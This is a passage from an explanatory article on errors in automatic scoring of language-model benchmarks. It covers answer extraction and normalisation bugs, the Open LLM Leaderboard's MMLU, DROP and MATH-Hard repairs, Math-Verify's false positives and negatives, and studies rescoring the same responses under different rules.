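The gold answer can also include its own tolerance. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) stores some answers as ranges, such as "5-10" or "greater than 100", and accepts any value inside them. This lets the question writer decide how precise an answer must be. The scorer has to handle ranges, and the study uses a language model for this. XTuner's flexible pattern would extract 5 and then −10 from "5-10".

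### The EffGen rules, step by step

The appendix of *EffGen* gives a numeric rule for GSM8K, GSM-Plus, MATH-500 (competition problems) and a set of number-list tasks. The scorer takes the last match of `\d+(\.\d+)?` (digits with an optional decimal part) in the last "Final Answer" section. It then removes commas, handles scientific notation and rounds to two decimals. The answer is correct if it differs from the gold answer by less than 0.01.

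The order matters. If the code follows it as printed, the pattern has already split some numbers before the clean-up starts:

| Final answer | Number extracted |
|---|---|
| -5 | 5 |
| 1,250 | 250 |
| 3.2e5 | 5 |
| 3/4 | 4 |

Removing commas from "250" can't restore the missing thousands digit. The framework scored as high as 95.75% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-32B, so the actual code may well clean the text first. The printed settings also list a blank line followed by "Final Answer:" as a stop sequence, so a model that introduced its answer this way would stop before writing the number the scorer needs.

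Rounding before the comparison means the tolerance has almost no effect. Two numbers with two decimals are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, so the rule should accept only answers that are equal after rounding. But computers store most decimals inexactly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.06 minus 0.05 comes out slightly below 0.01, so a response of 0.06 is accepted when the gold answer is 0.05. However, 0.02 minus 0.01 comes out at exactly the stored value of 0.01, so 0.02 is rejected when the gold answer is 0.01. Comparing the unrounded numbers would avoid the problem in most cases.

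A short test before the evaluation would catch most of these errors. The Turkish benchmark team ran its scoring rules on the gold answers before scoring any model. With the EffGen rules as printed, that test could flag a gold answer stored as "1,250", which the pattern reads as 250, but not one stored as "1250". It could also miss the lost minus sign, because -5 still matches itself if the scorer strips the sign from both copies. The test therefore also needs correct answers in other formats, such as "1,250" for 1250, and wrong answers, such as 5 for -5, 15 for 1.5 and 1930 for 1945.

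## What leaderboard failures revealed

A leaderboard runs the same benchmarks on many models and ranks them by score, so scoring errors that affect some models more than others can change the ranking. Between 2023 and 2025, Hugging Face had to repair or withdraw three benchmarks on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared openly available models. A smaller leaderboard, on Australian clinical policy, changed its scoring in September 2026.

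### MMLU: one benchmark, three programs

In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard ran lm-evaluation-harness, while the LLaMA team had adapted the code of MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares both with a third version, from Stanford's evaluation software HELM. All three programs showed the model five worked examples and then the question, but they awarded the point differently:

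| Implementation | The model gets the point if |
|---|---|
| Original | the correct letter is the most probable of A, B, C and D |
| HELM | the next token it writes is the correct letter |
| Harness, January 2023 | the correct option in full, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", is the most probable of the four |

These are the scores for six of the eight models tested:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
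|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon-40B is third in the first two columns and first in the last. The harness also narrowed the range of scores, lowering those of the strong models and raising those of the weak ones. Under the original program, GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B scored little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. A weak model may give the text of the right option a high probability without linking it to the right letter, as Chinchilla 7B seems to have done.

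Only HELM matched text the model generated. If the most probable next token is "Zygote" and the correct letter comes second, HELM gives no point, but the original program does because it compares only the four letters.

If the correct letter is the most probable of all tokens, it is also the most probable of the four answer letters. So with identical prompts and letter tokens, the original score could never be lower than HELM's. But HELM's score was higher for five of the eight models, by up to 2.4 points, so something other than the matching rule must have affected the scores.

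Differences in the prompts may explain some of the variation in scores. The original and HELM prompts open with a line naming the subject, which the harness leaves out. HELM and the harness put "Question:" before the question, and only the harness puts "Choices:" before the options. The order of the worked examples could also vary. Hugging Face ran each program as a whole, so its results don't show how much of LLaMA-65B's 14.9-point gap between HELM and the harness came from scoring and how much from wording. Scoring the full options is probably the main cause, since the original and HELM also word their prompts differently but agree to within 2.4 points on every model.

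A volunteer, ollmer, led the changes to make the harness match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model. That made the leaderboard comparable with the LLaMA paper, but it doesn't prove that comparing letters is the better measure. Hugging Face notes that restricting the model to four letters may help weak models too much.

Disagreements over MMLU scores continued after the repair. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang later compared the published scores of 25 models with scores they measured themselves. They scored the letter each model generated, because some companies' interfaces no longer returned token probabilities. All eight closed models scored 1.4 to 5.0 points below their makers' figures, whereas 16 of the 17 open ones scored at most 0.2 points below. Makers may have used prompts that suited their own models, as Mai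 and Liang document for Google's Gemini Ultra. Format also matters. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they told it to answer with only a single letter.

### DROP: a line break and a full stop

Later in 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to its leaderboard. In this benchmark, models read a paragraph and answer questions that require steps such as counting or sorting. Three weeks later, Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* analysis reported that most models had an F1 score below 10 out of 100. F1 here measures how many words the response and the gold answer share. Strong models usually do well on most benchmarks, but for all except a few models, the DROP score bore little relation to the average on the leaderboard's four original tests.

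One cause was the order of steps in the normaliser. In Hugging Face's example, the gold answer is 10. The model wrote 10, left a blank line and went on with "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". This is what happened to the start of that response, with ⏎ for a line break:

| Step | Gold answer | Start of response |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 10 | 10⏎⏎Passage: |
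| Split at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars | 10 | 10⏎⏎Passage: |
| Delete punctuation | 10 | 10⏎⏎Passage |
| Rewrite numbers as decimals | 10.0 | 10⏎⏎Passage |
| Tidy white space and capitals | 10.0 | 10 passage |

The program didn't split words at line breaks, so it treated "10⏎⏎Passage" as one word and didn't parse the number in it. It replaced the line breaks with a space only after the step that would have turned 10 into 10.0. The response then contained the word "10", which didn't match the gold answer "10.0", so a correct answer scored zero.

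Tidying the white space first would have fixed the mismatch, but the response would still have had an F1 of only 25%. Hugging Face lists seven distinct words in it after normalisation, and only one would have matched, giving a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1.

The extra words appeared because generation stopped only at a full stop. A model that followed the worked examples closely would write its answer, leave a blank line and start another passage, continuing until the end of that passage's first sentence. Zeno, a team that joined the investigation, examined five models in detail and found that high-quality models with long outputs had lower F1 scores.

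The same stop signal cut off decimals. If the gold answer was 12.25, a model could write "12", reach the decimal point and stop. None of the five models got any decimal answers right. The fault could also produce false positives, since a model about to answer 12.7 would be marked correct if the gold answer was 12.

As a partial fix, Hugging Face cut the stored responses at their first line break and rescored them. The new scores correlated well with those on the other benchmarks. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the trace above, because a team that expects a correlation may stop looking for errors once it finds one.

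Rescoring couldn't restore digits the models had never generated. In 10% of cases, the gold answer was a decimal and the response began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. Of the other responses, 40% ended in a number that the stop signal might have cut off. Hugging Face concluded that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP.

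The harness had followed DROP's official code very closely, so returning to the official version would not have fixed the problem. Hugging Face withdrew the benchmark from its leaderboard pending a new version.

### MATH-Hard: three kinds of repair

In July 2024, a user pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72 on the mathematics test in the leaderboard's second version (invalid-access, 2024, *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*). Another user suspected the parser. Qwen models also scored far below the figures their makers reported, which led Hugging Face to find the fault.

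The test, MATH-Hard, contains 1,324 problems from the highest difficulty level of the MATH dataset. Five worked examples showed the model how to end its response: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old scorer searched for this wording, parsed the answer with SymPy, a software library for algebra, and compared the result with the gold answer.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced this scorer with its own library and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. On average, a model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. The published examples show repairs at three steps:

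| Step | Example | Old scorer | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a LaTeX box | Nothing | 5 |
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9", with a LaTeX fraction | Nothing | 1/9 |
| Parsing | 100% | Nothing | 1 |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The equation |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Different | Equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | Different | Equal |

The equation in the table suggests that the old scorer may have been too lenient as well as too strict. If it also reduced the gold equation to 0, it would have accepted any equation it reduced to 0.

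The extraction errors mainly hit models that didn't copy the required sentence. DeepSeek models put their answers in boxes, which the old scorer couldn't extract, and their scores almost tripled under the new one. A benchmark may treat the required format as part of the task, but that doesn't justify the parsing and comparison errors. A model could write the required sentence perfectly and still lose the point because its answer was an interval or a matrix.

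Hugging Face doesn't report how much each kind of repair contributed. Scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and Hugging Face attributes these gains to better handling of sets and matrices. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. The top four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

### Whether looser matching accepts wrong answers

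The decimal 0.333333 differs from 1/3 by only a third of a millionth, so accepting it seems harmless unless the question asks for an exact value. The risk of accepting a wrong answer grows as the allowed difference widens. In the bug report *Some wrong cases*, xiaobanni (2025) argued that Math-Verify should also accept 100/3 for 33.3. The maintainer considered setting the precision from the number of decimals in the answer, but decided against it because it could easily create false positives. Under one version, 0.1299 would have matched 0.1.

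In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested several scorers on whole numbers that were wrong by one. Math-Verify rejected all of them. Another scorer, which had a relative tolerance of 0.01%, rejected every wrong number it judged when the gold answer was below 10,000. It accepted every one when the gold answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

Reading 100% as 1 is riskier. The rule in Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* documentation converts percentages to fractions, so 10% becomes 0.1. If the correct answer is 1% and the benchmark stores it as "1", a scorer with this rule would accept "100%" and, as in the marbles example, reject "1%". ArtiomNosov reports a mismatch of this kind in *Enhance percentage handling to accept raw numbers without % symbol*, where the library didn't accept 28 as equal to 28%. In Xin's tests, Math-Verify accepted all 20 answers with a percent sign when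 set to look for LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, and none when set to look for plain expressions.

The bug report also contains real false positives. Math-Verify read the mixed number 2½ as 2 times ½ and so accepted 1 as correct. The maintainer then fixed this error. In another test, xiaobanni left out the dollar signs that mark LaTeX, and the library accepted 1 for a gold answer of 1√19. It rejected the same answer when the dollar signs were included.

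The library has some protection against answers that repeat the question. If the gold answer is an interval, the library rejects an equivalent inequality by default, because a model could otherwise get the point by copying the inequality it was supposed to solve.

False positives seem rare on responses from strong models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based scorers, including Math-Verify, on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers each scorer accepted were correct.

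A low false-positive rate is less reassuring for weak models. Suppose a scorer accepts one wrong answer in twenty. For a model with 90 right answers out of 100, it would accept half a wrong answer on average, so 99.4% of the accepted answers would be correct. For a model with only 5 right answers, it would accept almost five wrong ones, which would add about as many points as the average gain on MATH-Hard. False positives probably don't explain that gain, because most of the repairs Hugging Face shows recover answers that any reader would accept. But Hugging Face doesn't report how many wrong answers the new scorer accepted. Reading a sample of the newly accepted responses, especially from the weakest models, would show whether false positives explain the gain.

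Math-Verify also still rejects correct answers, although Hugging Face called the problems in its examples "completely fixed". Xin rewrote gold answers without changing their value. When set to look for LaTeX, the library accepted 79.9% of the rewrites, and white space and punctuation caused 93.0% of its failures. For example, it rejected ½ when a full stop followed it. Models produce such variants less often than Xin's test did, so these figures don't measure how many benchmark points are lost.

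The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify may fail on problems with several answers, and that parsing a gold answer can change it. The Skywork team therefore compares the parsed response with the original gold text before trying the library's comparison.

### AusClinBench: correct answers in other words

*AusClinBench* asks each question twice, once alone and once with the text of the official rule that the gold answer is based on. In early September 2026, 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs were marked wrong both times. A model that fails with the rule in its prompt may have reasoned badly, or the scorer may have rejected a correct answer.

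The benchmark's author inspected most of the questions involved and found many correct answers that were written differently from the gold answer. Models had written "the entire limb" where the gold answer was "entire_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" where it was "clinically necessary". Some had written "2–6" with a dash instead of a hyphen.

Eleven questions had free-text gold answers of this kind. The author gave each a list of options and reran the models on it, converting two questions on September 6 and nine on September 7. The number of failures fell after the second change:

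| Pairs wrong both times | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nine converted questions | 107 | 16 |
| All other questions, not rerun | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 168 | 77 |

The scoring rule was still exact match, but models now chose from a list instead of producing the answer themselves. This raised the chance of guessing a converted field correctly from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. The drop of 91 therefore reflects both fewer false negatives and an easier test, and the published data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

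A normaliser that ignores differences in case, underscores, dashes and leading articles recovered 25 of the original 107 failures. Most of the other 82 were worded differently from the gold answer, so a person would have to decide which were right. Marking those 82 stored answers by hand would show how many correct answers exact match had rejected, without making the task easier.

Individual questions show the same ambiguity. Without the rule in the prompt, adding answer options to one question raised the number of models marked correct from 0 to 27 out of 28. Either the models had known the answer and worded it differently, or the options made it easier to find. The options didn't make every question easy, since only 15 of the 28 models answered another converted question correctly, even with the rule in the prompt.

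After the change, every model's score without the rule rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, so scores from before and after aren't comparable. Writing answer options at the start would have avoided this problem, but the questions would have tested recognition from then on. For questions that should stay open-ended, the author could instead store several accepted wordings.

### Errors that nobody notices

All four faults were found because someone had a reason to distrust the scores. LLaMA's score could be compared with a published result, and DROP scores were inconsistent with results on other benchmarks. An error that lowered every model's score by three points would not raise the same suspicion, because the test would look slightly harder. Four cases found this way can't show how common scoring errors are.

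*AusClinBench* had an error that was much harder to spot. The gold answer to a question about preventing a second attack of rheumatic fever came from a 2017 review, which Australia's guideline had replaced in 2020. Nineteen of 28 models lost the point for giving the current answer, and eight gained it for giving the old one. The error changed each model's score by only 0.7 points. It went unnoticed from the first run in July until October, when the author found it while examining results on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health.

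People are also probably more likely to notice false negatives than false positives. Developers have a strong reason to inspect the scorer when their model scores 3%, but little reason to complain when it scores five points too high. The four cases mostly involve correct answers that scorers rejected, but that alone doesn't show that scorers rarely accept wrong ones.

Studies that measure scorers directly give better evidence, though their results vary widely. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of scoring errors, mostly in training. They report that rule-based scorers reject 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. In one test on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based scorer rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

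A scorer's error rate can also depend on the model being scored. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, partly because the strong models solved problems with more complicated answers. This would narrow the gap between the models' scores without making any single score look implausible.

Evaluators can look for scoring errors before a score looks absurd. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, scored answers with both a SymPy parser and a model judge. People reviewed every case in which the two disagreed, which was fewer than 1% of answers. If the parser found a formatting error, MathArena prompted the tested model to restate its answer. In August 2026, MathArena replaced the parser with one based on a model judge. The earlier procedure took little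 human time, but it couldn't catch mistakes that the parser and the judge both made. To find those, people would have to check a random sample of the answers on which the two agreed.

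## Experiments that score the same responses by different rules

Researchers can measure how a scoring rule affects accuracy by storing one set of responses and scoring it under two rules. The prompt, model and responses stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the scorer. Running the model again would add random variation and often change the prompt or token limit, as in the comparison of three MMLU programs.

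A person or another model has to read and label the responses to determine which scorer is right, because the difference between the two scores doesn't show this.

### Losses at extraction and at comparison

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues rescored responses from 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks: six multiple-choice tests, four sets of questions about a passage and five sets of mathematics problems. The prompt specified a last line of the form "Final answer: X", and a pattern-based scorer searched for it.

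The scorer used exact match only for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for passage answers and Math-Verify for mathematics. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Identical texts get full marks under ROUGE-L, so exact match would have rejected at least as many passage answers as ROUGE-L did.

The reference labels came from another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which read the question, the gold answer and the whole response. Eleven people checked 3,212 of the labels and agreed with 97.5% of them. About a third of the 80 disagreements were over answers that a reader could reasonably mark either way.

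These are some of the differences between the scorer's accuracy and the labelled accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Benchmark | Total | At extraction | At comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | MATH | −73.1 | −71.5 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | Multiple choice | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B | Multiple choice | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 |
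| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Passages | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 |
| Llama-3 1B | Passages | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 |

The scorer couldn't extract an answer from 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's responses on MATH, although most of them were correct. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was only 18.5%, so a larger model doesn't always follow the format better. A small change of wording, such as "The final answer is 45", would be enough to make extraction fail.

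With Qwen-3 32B, by contrast, the scorer nearly always found the answer line on the multiple-choice tests but rejected many correct answers. The model fell 17.6 places on average in the ranking of 36, while Qwen-3 4B rose 3.5. On MMLU-Pro, the 32B model lost 37.7 points and the 4B model lost 8.5, so the 32B model needed a true lead of more than 29 points to score higher.

On passages, nearly every model lost many points, mostly because its answers were longer than the gold answers. Gemma-3 4B lost 30.8 points but fell only 1.5 places in the ranking. The scores were therefore less misleading for ranking models than for measuring reading ability.

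Extraction failures are just as uneven across models in a test of 18 models on medical images. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* reports that a regular expression rejected 23.0% of responses about tumours and lesions overall, but 85% of those from Llama-3.2-11B. A second model then read the same stored responses, which raised the share with a usable answer from 77.0% to 89.7%, though usable answers are not necessarily correct.

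### Why correct letters didn't match

A loss of 23.3 points in the comparison step is surprising when the answer is a single letter. The scorer probably failed to reduce "B) bank" to "B". The prompt lists the options as "A)", "B)" and so on, and the pattern captures the rest of the answer line, including any option text that Qwen-3 32B repeated. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say they adapted their rules from lm-evaluation-harness, but they don't describe a step that keeps only the letter.

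A short published scoring function, *eval_multi_choice*, avoids the problem by capturing only one letter from A to F after "Final Answer:". It returns B for "Final answer: B) bank". (Like MMLU-Pro's main pattern, it would also read "Both" as B.)

The pattern of losses fits this explanation, but LaTeX formatting could also account for it. Qwen-3 32B lost 5.8 points at comparison on TruthfulQA and 37.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. TruthfulQA's options are mostly full sentences, which a model may be less inclined to copy out. But models tend to use LaTeX when answering science questions, and a letter inside a LaTeX box would fail at comparison too. In the one comparison failure that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues print, Falcon-3 7B put the correct answer to a mathematics problem, 45, in a box, and the scorer rejected it.

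The team has released all the responses, so counting the captured strings would settle the question. If either explanation is right, the 23.8 points come from one missing clean-up step, and a scorer that isolates the letter would recover most of them. The result would still show that a small omission can move a model 18 places, but it would be much weaker evidence about multiple-choice scores from evaluators whose scorers include that step.

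### What the token limit explains

The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. The researchers don't report how many responses hit the limit, but their other figures give a rough bound. If the label marks a response correct, the response presumably contained the answer, so the limit didn't cost the model that answer. Only the remaining extraction failures can be answers lost to the limit. All figures are percentages of responses:

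| Model | Benchmark | No answer extracted | Of these, labelled correct | Wrong or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | MATH | 92.1 | 71.5 | 20.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | GPQA | 51.1 | 22.3 | 28.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | GPQA | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 30.0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 43.3 |

The token limit probably explains most of Qwen-3 32B's extraction failures on AIME 2024. The model had the same format instruction for all the mathematics problems, yet its extraction failure rate rose from 0.6% on GSM8K to 6.3% on MATH and 50.0% on AIME, as one would expect if harder problems used up the tokens. On GPQA, the cause varies by model. Formatting accounted for at least 22.3 percentage points of OLMo-3 32B's 51.1% extraction failure rate.

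Cut-off responses lower both the labelled accuracy and the scorer's accuracy, because the labels should mark them wrong too, so they don't inflate the losses in the first table. A different limit would change both accuracies, but it might not change the gap between them much.

According to the labels, Ministral-3 14B solved half of the 30 AIME 2024 problems without writing an answer line that the scorer could find, and it is unclear why. The model may have used another format, or unfinished work may have been labelled correct. People agreed with 98.7% of the labels they checked on this benchmark, but that average covers 36 models, and most of their answers were wrong and easy to reject. Someone should read these 15 responses before relying on the Ministral result.

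### Where the scorer was too generous

A few differences are positive, meaning scores were higher under the scorer than under the labels. On GPQA, the difference was 5.8 points for Apertus 8B, 3.1 for Phi-4 3.6B and 2.5 for Gemma-3 1B.

These net gains are smaller than the underlying errors, which partly cancel out. The scorer and the labels disagreed on 13.6% of Gemma-3 1B's GPQA responses. To produce a net difference of +2.5 points, the scorer must have accepted about 8% of all responses despite an "incorrect" label and rejected about 5.6% despite a "correct" one.

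An exact match on a letter could accept a wrong response if the model argued for a wrong option but then wrote the correct letter. A judge that read the whole response could reasonably reject it. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since people disagreed with 2.7% of those they checked on GPQA. Label errors could explain Gemma's net gain, but they would explain Apertus's only if they were unusually common for that model.

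### A trained judge beside the pattern

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then trained a small classifier, BERT-as-a-Judge, to replace the pattern, using about a million responses labelled by Nemotron. It has 210 million parameters, takes the question, the response and the gold answer as input, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A response that scores above 0.5 counts as correct.

The table gives the share of responses on which each method agreed with the labels. In the middle column, the pattern-based scorer marks whatever it can extract, and the classifier marks only the extraction failures:

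| Type of question | Pattern alone | Pattern, then classifier | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Passages | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Using the classifier only when extraction fails recovers less than a fifth of the possible gain on multiple choice and passages, and about two fifths on mathematics. Most of the scorer's mistakes were therefore on answers it had extracted, and counting only extraction failures would miss them.

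Agreement with the labels rises from 73.3% to 93.7% on MATH, but only from 87.7% to 89.8% on AIME 2024. High agreement is also easier to reach on AIME, because about 80% of the responses were wrong and a scorer that rejected everything would agree with the labels that often.

The summary table lists the pattern-based scorer's agreement on GPQA as 68.0%, which looks like a mistake, because the figures for the 36 individual models average 86.5%. A scorer that rejected every GPQA response would get about 68%. By that 86.5% average, the classifier's 93.5% is about 7 points better, not 25.

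The comparison favours the classifier because Nemotron produced both the labels used to train it and the labels used to test it. If Nemotron makes systematic mistakes, the classifier may have learned them, and its agreement with the test labels would overstate its accuracy. However, human checkers disagreed with about 3% of the labels on multiple choice and passages and 1% on mathematics. Even if every such error had helped the classifier and hurt the pattern, the classifier would still lead on all three types.

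The classifier also worked on unfamiliar models. Leaving a model family's responses out of the training data usually lowered agreement on that family by about a point or less. The classifier takes about 200 milliseconds per response on a laptop processor. The model card, artefactory's *BERTJudge*, recommends a version trained on responses to prompts without a format instruction. That version is better on free-form passage answers (91.6% agreement against 84.3%) but worse on formatted ones (85.8% against 89.2%), so the choice should depend on the prompt.

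### Three scorers on the same mathematics

A scorer that looks for one answer format can fail badly when the model has learned another. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows this with two Qwen3 models on MATH-500 and AIME. The prompt asked for a last line of the form "Answer: X", but the models had learned in training to put answers in a LaTeX box and often wrote only the box.

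The first scorer looked for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compared strings after some clean-up. The second did the same but fell back on the boxed answer. The third passed the whole response to Math-Verify, which can recognise mathematically equal expressions. Each model answered every problem eight times, and all three scorers marked the same responses:

| Model | Test | "Answer:" only | With boxed fallback | Math-Verify |
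|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 5.00% | 73.33% | 75.83% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 2.08% | 76.67% | 80.00% |

Qwen3-8B's scores on MATH-500 differ by 77.8 points between the two scorers. On the same test, the larger model leads by 16.5 points under the first scorer but trails by 6.4 points under the second.

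*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* attributes the 59.6-point difference between the first two scorers to extraction and the remaining 18.2 points to recognising equal expressions. The first attribution is sound because only the fallback changed. The second is less certain because Math-Verify also extracts answers in its own way. It raised the four AIME scores by 1.3 to 3.3 points, even though AIME answers are whole numbers and are rarely written in different but algebraically equal forms. Some of the gain on MATH-500 may therefore also come from extraction. Separating the two effects would require running both comparison methods on the same extracted strings.

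Most of the published examples clearly correct scoring mistakes, such as rejecting 0.5 for 1/2 or 2√2 for √8. Another accepts x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)². The two are equal, but the expanded form would be wrong if the problem asked for the factorised one.

These results also suggest a cause for the losses that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes. Their scorer used Math-Verify too, but Qwen-3 8B lost 25.0 points at the comparison step on MATH, against 1.4 on GSM8K. When Math-Verify was given whole responses, it marked 96.35% of the same model's answers correct. The prompts and token limits differed, but much of the 25-point loss probably came from how the scorer passed the extracted text to the library.

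The mismatch can also distort the measured effect of training. The same post reports on a method that teaches Qwen3 to write shorter solutions. After training, the models more often ended with the "Answer:" line and sometimes left out the box. The change in accuracy on MATH-500 depended on the scorer:

| Model | "Answer:" only | With boxed fallback | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +66.42 points | +7.55 points | −3.35 points |
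| Qwen3-14B | +49.12 points | +12.82 points | −3.53 points |

The post recommends using the same scorer before and after training, which is necessary but not sufficient. Each column does this, yet the columns differ on whether training helped. The scorer must also parse both formats equally well.

Math-Verify's default settings can miss an unboxed answer such as "Answer: Evelyn", because outside LaTeX they look for numbers and arithmetic. An added second pass puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and tries again. This recovered 129 of 4,000 responses from the trained 8B model and 219 from the trained 14B model, but added at most 0.73 points to the untrained models' scores. With the second pass, the 8B model's drop in score shrinks to less than a point, and the 14B model gains between 1.2 and 1.9 points. However, a response with two conflicting answers is marked correct if either is right.

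### Rewording answers known to be correct

Researchers can also test a scorer without a model, by rewriting answers that it accepts without changing their meaning. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, did this with the official scorer of DROP. They changed American spellings to other accepted ones, or changed dates from the format "April 21, 2025" to "21 April 2025".

They started with 23 candidate answers and dropped 11 whose original form didn't get full credit. That left 12 pairs of original and rewritten answers from 11 questions, six with a spelling change and six with a date change. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, so the scorer accepted only four of the 12 rewritten answers. The sample is tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for the change is wide, from −92.3 to −36.4 points, but even its upper end is a large loss.

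F1, which gives credit for shared words, fell from 100% to 77.2%, entirely because of the spelling changes. Reordering a date doesn't change its words, so the rewritten dates still scored 100% on F1, even where they failed exact match.

The 66.7-point loss applies only to answers that a model words in the other convention. A model that writes American English wouldn't lose these points, and few DROP answers differ between the two conventions, so the effect on an overall DROP score is probably small. But the loss would be systematic, because a model that prefers British spelling would lose points on every answer where the spellings differ.

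TruthfulQA's scorer for written answers was less sensitive to rewriting. It marks a response correct if the response is more similar to a correct reference answer than to any incorrect one. In 33 pairs of original and rewritten answers, two of its similarity measures marked 97.0% correct both before and after rewriting, although the rewritten answers were less similar to the correct references. Nayeem and Rafiei also tried exact match on the same 33 rewritten answers, and none passed.

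### A leaderboard under matching and under a judge

Pall's benchmark on Indian financial regulation shows how far rankings can move when a judge rescores the same responses. Pall tested twelve models on its 406 questions. The matching procedure, which Pall calls strict, tries four rules in turn: exact match after clean-up, a fuzzy match on words, a comparison of the sets of numbers in the two answers, and a yes/no check. A small language model, phi4-mini, then judged every response except those to the yes/no questions.

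| Model | Matching | Rank | Judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 1 | 89.7% | 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 3 | 88.6% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 10 | 94.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 12 | 92.4% | 7 (tied) |

Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with so few models (p = 0.39). The ranking under one method was no useful guide to the ranking under the other, but this result doesn't show that the rankings are opposed.

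A third policy counts a response as correct if either method accepts it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill then rises from last place to a tie for first, at 98.0%. This policy cannot lower a score, and it keeps every false positive from either method. It also narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 14.5 points under matching to 3.9.

The judge, phi4-mini, isn't a reliable standard either. Outside the yes/no questions, matching had rejected 99 DeepSeek responses, and the judge accepted 93 of them. Pall read by hand a sample of responses on which phi4-mini and a second judge had disagreed, which included 14 of the 99. Phi4-mini had accepted ten of those 14, and Pall rejected seven of the ten. A sample of disputed cases overstates the judge's general error rate, but this one suggests that DeepSeek's score rose partly because the judge was lenient.

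After adjusting for the task and the model, Pall found that the length of a response didn't predict which rejected responses the judge would accept. Length had seemed an obvious explanation for the disagreements, because the number rule requires identical sets of numbers and a response that shows its working usually contains extra ones. The cause of the disagreements is still unknown.

### Fuzzy matching can accept the opposite answer

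Pall's matching procedure is strict about some things and very lenient about others. The fuzzy rule accepts a match when `token_set_ratio`, a function from the text-matching library RapidFuzz, returns a similarity of at least 0.72. The function compares the sets of words in the two texts and returns the maximum if every word of one appears in the other, whatever else the longer text contains.

If the gold answer is "applicable" and the model writes "not applicable", the similarity is 1.00 because the response contains the only word in the gold answer. The scorer therefore accepts the opposite of the correct answer, and no threshold can prevent this because 1.00 is the highest possible score.

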